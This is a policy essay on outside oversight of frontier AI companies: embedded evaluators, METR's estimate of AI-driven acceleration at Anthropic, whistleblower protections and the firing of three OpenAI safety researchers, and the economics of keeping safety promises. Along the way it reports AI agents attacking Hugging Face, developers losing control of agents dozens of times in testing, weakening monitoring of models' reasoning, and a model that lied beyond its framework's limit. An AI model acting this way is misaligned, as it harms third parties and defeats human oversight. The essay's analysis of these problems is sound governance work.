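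OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

This is a reasonable defence of the programme, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Altman promised access like an employee's, and an OpenAI safety researcher doesn't need permission to speak to a colleague. Von Arx is right that these terms fall well short of that. They are also weaker than METR's terms at Anthropic, which Altman had pledged to match.

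OpenAI does better than Anthropic in one respect, because it has brought in four organisations with different skills, whereas Anthropic has given one organisation broad access and the others much less. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions call for several organisations. OpenAI also calls this a first phase, so it may give evaluators broader access later. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

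Mowshowitz is glad the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Accord's requirement for an external evaluator is vaguer than the pledge and much easier to satisfy. If OpenAI now treats the Accord as its only promise on this subject, it will have weakened its commitment without formally amending anything.

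### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's own research?

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most ambitious assessment of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from using AI. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

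METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said this project began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the project and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also had internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, as well as test scores for models Anthropic hadn't released.

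METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on choices in the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

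Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade. Progress on messier work, which makes up much of most people's jobs, may have been slower (Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

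Companies usually get better models by using more computing power, but METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it rarely did research entirely on its own.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly, and because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

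METR also saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this either, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

### The report behind the report

The same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about these risks in its August Risk Report. METR had also read the private version, so it could compare the two.

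In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

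The figure matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the pace of AI progress to help define "highly capable" models, which are the ones covered by its remaining promises to delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing about her colleagues' report, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

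She may be wrong. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest calculation AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on whether the threshold counts the whole acceleration or only the part due to AI, and METR's estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2 anyway.

METR found that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though the sentence Anthropic published may have been technically accurate. This is the best example so far of what outsiders gain from access, because nobody could have found it by reading published documents.

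### What can a reader still check?

Anthropic had the right to redact any private information in METR's report, and METR discloses that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

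Readers can check METR's conclusions to very different degrees.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | The scores of released models | The scores of unreleased models, which Anthropic supplied |
| Faster growth in computing power isn't the cause | Rough outside estimates of Anthropic's computing power | Anthropic's internal figures |
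| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Very little | The interviews, the internal data and METR's judgement |
| No major obstacle is visible for the next 12 months | Whether progress has slowed by November 2027 | The analysis of possible obstacles, which Anthropic redacted |
| Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration | The public wording | The private version, apart from what METR was able to share |

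The first conclusion is the easiest to test. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, and METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can run the same benchmarks and check whether the scores fit the conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that until then, someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

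The 80% figure is much harder to test because testing it would require a second team with the same access. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR wasn't paid, it reported the results that weakened its case as well as those that supported it, and Mowshowitz says its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. McCandlish also agreed with many of its conclusions, but his agreement counts for less because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

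McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to speed up, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

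The argument for redaction is sound for some of the evidence. A description of a new training method would help competitors and do little for most readers. But redaction also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which redactions prevented a dangerous leak and which only protected a commercial advantage. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government body read the unredacted report and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. This would give readers a second opinion on the evidence without revealing the training methods to competitors.

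### Small teams on the company's terms

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that people with employee-level access also get as many documents as an employee does. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them.

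Six people can't read everything, but they don't have to if they can choose what to look at and the company can't predict their choice. A tax inspector who opens a few files at random can deter cheating in all the files. METR's terms at Anthropic seem broad enough for this. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are too narrow, because OpenAI agrees in advance which models, periods and questions Apollo will examine.

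The companies also choose their evaluators. METR is a credible choice, but it has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and written the only joint assessment of four companies. Any blind spot METR has will probably affect all of this work. METR also has a reason to be careful about what it criticises, because if it lost a company's trust, it would lose access that no other organisation could quickly replace.

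So far the companies have had little reason to punish an evaluator. In each of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the argument but agreed that the risk was low. A finding of high risk the week before a launch would be a much harder test. Under the published terms, METR could make that finding public but couldn't delay the release.

Almost all of this work has also been about risk. METR examined what agents could do, how well companies monitored them and how fast AI was progressing. It came closest to checking compliance when it asked whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in the company's policy. None of these assessments was a compliance review, so an evaluator could conclude that a model is safe without noticing that executives approved its release before the required report was finished.

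The current agreements allow some checks of this kind. Anthropic lets METR publish findings about the company's safety practices as well as its models, so METR could compare the date of a release decision with that of the report that should have preceded it. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results when deciding whether a model is ready for public release.

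## What can employees reveal, and what happens to them when they do?

If Anthropic approved a release before finishing a required report, METR could find out by comparing the dates of the approval and the report. METR would have a much harder time finding out that a safety researcher had objected in a meeting and that an executive had told her to drop it. If nobody wrote that down, only the people who were there can report it.

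Something similar may have happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 October 2026, twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman, citing a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The warnings presumably became public because somebody talked to a reporter, since OpenAI hadn't mentioned them in August when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the group (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

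An employee's account can be incomplete. An engineer who doesn't know that executives asked another team to deal with her warning may think they ignored it. But without her account, an outsider wouldn't know to ask about the warning.

### Why staff keep quiet

To show that executives overruled a recommendation, an employee usually has to say what the recommendation was. That may mean revealing test results, a security weakness or plans for an unreleased model. Companies have good reasons to keep such information secret, but a confidentiality agreement that protects it can also stop staff from revealing that anyone objected.

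Staff also have a lot of money at stake. Frontier developers pay people partly in shares, and employees of a private company often can't sell theirs until the company arranges a sale. Someone whose savings depend on the next sale has a strong reason to avoid a dispute. Dismissal can also damage a career, because the field has only a handful of large employers and all of them value discretion.

The law may not help either, because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise may not be illegal. When OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week in 2024, a tester who complained to a regulator would have struggled to name a law the company had broken. She might have argued that OpenAI had misled its customers, but that is a difficult legal claim, and her career could have depended on it.

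### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise it.

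Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the terms. But the threat could have kept former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know that it wouldn't.

In June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In the text, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to:

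1. drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
2. provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the most demanding for a company, because any employee could decide for herself that the other channels had failed. A company with valuable secrets would be reluctant to leave that decision to thousands of staff.

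Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. But Obsolete reports that Altman, the chief executive, was an original member of the committee and stayed on it until later that year. Until he left, any employee who took a complaint about him to the committee would have been complaining to a group that included him.

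Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail made their warning hard to assess, but it also illustrated their complaint, since they had probably agreed to keep those details secret.

Anthropic included some of these ideas in Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also promised a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

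### What California law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 has given some of these protections legal force since January 2026. As enacted, its main whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a biosecurity researcher, but probably not a product manager who overheard an executive dismiss the researcher's warning. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the product manager if he reported a breach of another law.

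A covered employee can report two kinds of problem if she has reasonable cause to believe they exist. One is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The other is a violation of the law's rules on frontier AI. Those rules require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee can now have a legal right to report a broken safety promise.

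A covered employee can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

The developer can't punish her for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on what they have done about it, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If she sues for retaliation, she first has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons.

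An employee could still struggle to use these protections. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate framework for legal purposes, so a company that breaks a promise in its better-known framework may not violate the law. The danger test is also hard to meet for an employee who thinks the company cut a model's testing short, because she may need the missing tests to identify a specific danger.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

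On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used a new technique that made its Astra model more powerful but revealed less of the model's thinking. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, so the report raised safety concerns as well as exposing a commercial secret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating the leak.

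*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

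The dismissals became public on 1 October. A week later the researchers began to describe what OpenAI had told them.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It hadn't approved Signal for this use, but Signal wasn't the sole reason for the firings |
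| Mikita Balesni | Helped investigate the attack and worked on keeping models' reasoning readable | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself |

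Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, with "no details on what I said or did or when", and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Part of the disagreement may be that OpenAI accepted Korbak's need to talk to METR but objected to his doing it on an app that erased the record. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the attack, and Korbak talked to him on Signal as well as on OpenAI's own Slack. Korbak also told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels". He replies that disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

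Balesni had also been in touch with Greenblatt about a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own version. He had also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

Wang says she opened one sensitive message by mistake because her phone combined the executive's inbox with her own. She told the executive immediately and again asked the IT team to remove her access, according to Financial Express.

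### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had worked within the company's norms at the time. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI had been developing its internal policies as it went along.

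They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let safety researchers keep talking openly to outside experts. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes their request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company agreed that it should preserve its ability to monitor models and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

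OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a statement to NPR, it said that each of the three fired employees had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

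Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and wanted answers by 13 November.

METR was among the four organisations OpenAI brought in on 16 November, so the researchers' fear that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR hasn't come true. Their concern about open dialogue looks better founded, since OpenAI's assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them.

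### What an outsider can't determine

OpenAI had a real leak to investigate. If the person it suspected had exchanged messages with its staff that later disappeared, it couldn't check whether they contained secrets. The company had also tolerated a lot of criticism. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so. Wang was one of well over a thousand AI company employees who signed a letter calling for slower development, so her signature alone is a poor explanation for her dismissal.

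Some evidence also supports the researchers. OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety advocates at the same time, two of whom had helped investigate its most embarrassing incident. OpenAI says Signal wasn't the whole reason for the firings and Wang's access wasn't a problem in itself, but it hasn't said publicly what the larger breach was. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit could explain this silence, but so could the lack of a good reason for the dismissals.

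There is also a precedent from 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board. According to thezvi, who largely sympathises with the three researchers, OpenAI at least told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it fired him for.

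Outsiders can't read the deleted messages or the policies as they stood in September. They also can't tell whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken employee for the same conduct. A reviewer could check this by looking at how the company treated other staff who used Signal for work or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. OpenAI could let its Safety and Security Committee commission such a review and publish the result without naming anyone. Even then the answer might be mixed, because a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively against people it finds troublesome. Balesni said part of him hoped the firing resulted from a badly run investigation by people short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

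Senate Bill 53 might not protect the three, even if their account is accurate. METR isn't one of the recipients the law permits, so a dismissal for talking to METR could fall outside the law's main protection. They would have a better argument if OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns with their managers and those concerns met the law's definition. In a lawsuit on that basis, OpenAI might have to produce the evidence it has kept private.

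Current employees have to decide what is safe to say without knowing any of this. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but it is plausible, because people who don't know which conversation led to a colleague losing his job will probably avoid all such conversations.

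### How could safety staff speak without leaking?

Publishing the safety team's plan before executives decide on a release is one way to let outsiders see whether executives followed it, without any employee having to reveal a secret. Take the imagined company whose biosecurity team finds a way past the safeguards that works one time in twenty. Suppose the team had announced two months earlier that it would recommend a general release only if such methods worked less than one time in a hundred. If the company then released the model to everyone and reported the one-in-twenty figure, any reader could see that executives had departed from the plan.

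Executives could still press the team to choose a number that is easier to meet before publication, or could leave the test result out of the system card. The team would need to change its plan when it learned something new, so it should publish dated revisions with reasons. Anthropic sets dated public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but these are the company's goals, and any argument between executives and safety staff is probably over by the time the goals appear. No major developer appears to publish in advance its safety team's own conditions for a release.

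A signed statement in the system card would be simpler. Named members of the safety team could state whether they recommended release, recommended it with conditions that the company met, or recommended against it. This would reveal an override without revealing anything about the model. The company should have to publish one of the three answers in every system card, because if it included the statement only when the team agreed, most readers wouldn't notice when it was missing.

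But executives often choose who signs. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group each year, and a member who expects to lose her place for refusing may sign anyway. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems publicly explained the decision, which shows that safety staff can comment on a launch under their own names, at least when the company wants to defend its decision. No major developer appears to routinely include such a signed statement in its system cards.

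Publishing dissents would also reveal the reasons for a disagreement. American law sets a precedent in medicine by requiring the Food and Drug Administration to note disagreements within its review team when it publishes its summary of certain new drug approvals. Anthropic did something close to this in October 2025, when it published a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team alongside a report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. However, the team was reviewing the company's argument about risk, not dissenting from a decision to release a model.

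A dissent might describe a weakness that criminals could use, so the company would sometimes need to withhold the details until it had fixed the problem. Executives could abuse this exception, or settle the argument informally before anyone writes a dissent. The first company to publish dissents would also look worse than a competitor whose staff disagree just as often in private. This is a good reason to require every developer to publish dissents instead of waiting for volunteers.

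Employees with a direct line to the board can get a launch stopped in time, which none of the published documents can do by itself. Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to share internal reports with directors, but a quarterly summary could arrive weeks after a release. Staff should be able to reach the chair of a safety committee the same day, without their managers finding out. Otherwise, executives could guess who had complained, or persuade directors before the directors heard from the employee. When an earlier OpenAI board commissioned an inquiry into Altman's conduct, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Balesni had access to a board member and still lost his job, though nobody outside can say whether that access had anything to do with his dismissal.

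A regulator is harder for executives to influence, but it may not know what to ask for. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). An employee who worked on one of those incidents could tell investigators which logs existed and who read them. The public might still learn nothing for years if the investigation stayed confidential.

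Private interviews with outside evaluators could make some of this public sooner. An evaluator could report, for example, that four of eleven testers thought they had too little time, without identifying any of them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, while OpenAI must approve any employee Apollo speaks to. Evaluators would do better to choose interviewees at random from a full staff list, so that being interviewed didn't mark anyone as a complainer.

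Even random selection won't help if employees think an honest answer could get them fired. Wang worries that they will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on what employees may say in these conversations, which channels they may use and when they need permission. If OpenAI had published such rules before the Hugging Face investigation, an outsider would have a much better chance of judging whether he broke them.

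## What makes a safety promise costly to break?

Employees and outside evaluators can reveal that a company broke a safety promise, but this changes little if the company loses nothing as a result. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied more often than the company's own framework allowed. Anyone could compare the model's published rate of lying with the published limit, but xAI said the limit didn't apply to that model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) had not yet taken effect, so xAI risked little more than criticism.

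### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and carry no penalty if false. A careful company and a reckless one can both write that safety is their highest priority, so the claim doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. Cheap talk is still informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. If a company warns customers that its model is bad at arithmetic, it is probably telling the truth, since the warning can only cost it sales. A promise to delay a profitable launch is harder to believe because the company will be tempted to break it.

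A costly signal is an action that a reckless company would find too expensive to copy. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They described four ways in which a signal can be costly, which would apply to safety promises roughly as follows:

1. A company ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to abandon, such as a chief executive's pledge to admit outside evaluators.
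2. It sinks costs by spending money it can't recover, for example on months of extra testing before a launch.
3. It pays in instalments if the commitment creates new costs every year, as a regular audit does.
4. It accepts a reducible cost if it pays now but may earn the money back later. Strong security is expensive, but it can attract business customers.

In a paper, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave Anthropic credit for delaying its Claude chatbot until a competitor had released a similar product. Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time, and Altman objected to the paper's comparison of the two companies. Delays are easy to misread, because a company may also hold back a product that isn't ready.

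A safety promise binds a company only if the company can't easily undo it. Anthropic could amend the policy that contained its old pledge to pause, so the pledge was weaker than it looked. The power of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee to halt a release is harder to escape, because it rests on an agreement with the California Attorney General.

Outsiders also have to be able to check the promise. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and dozens of co-authors argued that developers should make claims precise enough for others to prove them false, and should help people gather the evidence. Their ten proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of AI incidents, and precise measurement of computing power. Such measurement could have helped outsiders check OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing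 power to safety research.

### When does it pay to keep a promise?

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when

$$p \times F \ge g$$

Here *p* is the chance that someone finds and punishes the breach, *F* is the company's total loss if it is caught, and *g* is what it gains by breaking the promise.

The imagined company's biosecurity team needs three weeks to fix a model's safeguards. Suppose waiting would cost the company $30 million in profit. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to pay that fine, launching on time would leave it $29 million better off.

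Waiting would be the cheaper choice only if being caught cost the company at least $30 million when punishment was certain, or $100 million when the chance of punishment was 30%. An auditor who catches 80% of breaches would lower the necessary cost to $37.5 million if every breach found were punished. If only half were punished, the chance of punishment would fall to 40% and the necessary cost would rise to $75 million.

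A company that breaks a safety promise may be fined, but it may also lose customers, and a court may order it to change how it works or delay its next model. These consequences have different probabilities, so it makes sense to calculate the expected cost of each separately and add them up. The figures below are invented.

| Consequence | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
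| Maximum fine under SB 53 | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss of customers' trust | 30% | $60 million | $18 million |
| Court order that delays the next launch | 5% | $300 million | $15 million |
| Total | | | $33.1 million |

The company would now narrowly choose to keep its promise, but the fine barely affects that choice. A fine ten times as large would add only $0.9 million to the expected cost of breaking the promise. A published audit that doubled the chance of customers learning about the breach would add $18 million, making it a much stronger deterrent in this example.

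Customers care more about some dangers than others, though. They may leave a company whose agents delete their files, but the risk that a few users could build a biological weapon falls mostly on people who have never bought the product. If breaking a promise about that risk would cost the company only $10 million in lost business, the expected cost of breaking it falls to $18.1 million, and it pays to launch. Reputation is therefore likely to be the weakest deterrent for the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

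A rule that covers every developer can also reduce the temptation to break a safety promise. Part of the $30 million comes from customers who would switch to a competitor during the delay. If competitors had to meet the same standard before launching, waiting three weeks might cost only $10 million, and even the weaker set of consequences would be enough to deter the company. This supports Anthropic's argument that common rules work better than one company's promises.

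The calculation includes only money, so it leaves out executives who would delay a launch because they believed the model was dangerous. It also treats the company as a patient investor, but an executive about to sell shares may care much more about this month's launch than about a fine in three years.

### Why a published plan can become a vaguer one

Publishing a safety plan makes a company more likely to be caught breaking it, because employees, journalists and competitors can compare the plan with what the company does. It can also make the consequences worse, because a company that breaks a published plan has misled people as well as taken a risk. An executive who makes a public pledge also puts his own reputation at stake. When OpenAI announced its terms for outside assessors in November, critics could immediately compare them with Altman's pledge of "employee-like access".

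A company that expects this scrutiny has a reason to promise less. It could promise to release a model only if jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time, or it could promise to reduce jailbreaks "sufficiently". The first promise is more believable, but a breach of it is much easier to prove. Unless customers or regulators reward precision, the company's lawyers will probably prefer the second.

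Legal penalties can make this worse by giving companies a reason to write commitments that are easy to keep. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the less detailed framework it wrote for SB 53, because the document was designed to be easy to meet. Anthropic may also have wanted to keep experimenting with its detailed policy without every mistake counting as a violation.

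But even a framework written for legal purposes can lead to a complaint that the company broke it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second complaint by the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers.

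OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

The complaint is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a model. OpenAI may have broken this rule if it assessed the risk of losing control but left out the summary, or its own framework if it didn't assess the risk. OpenAI could argue that other tests in its system cards covered the same risk, but it would still have to explain the missing tiers. Three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

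Gallagher's solution is for someone else to write the standards. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting rules that companies' auditors apply, under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies to work out the technical methods.

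The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, counters that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is arguably stronger for leaving the details open. He is probably right about numerical limits, which could be out of date within months. A law could still require every framework to state a measurable condition for release and what the company will do if a model fails to meet it. The company would choose the number, but it couldn't use a vague word like "sufficiently" instead.

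### The chemical industry's experience

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme in which member companies agreed to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the early years, members assessed their own progress, and the association relied on peer pressure rather than penalties.

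In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from thousands of factories between 1987 and 1996 to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than usual for their part of the industry were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

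King and Lenox suggest that companies could join to improve their reputations and then do very little, because nobody punished them. Companies with the worst reputations also had the most to gain from joining. The study can't rule out that the programme improved the whole industry, for example by spreading better methods to companies that never joined. But it is strong evidence against assuming that companies that sign a safety pledge will be safer than those that don't.

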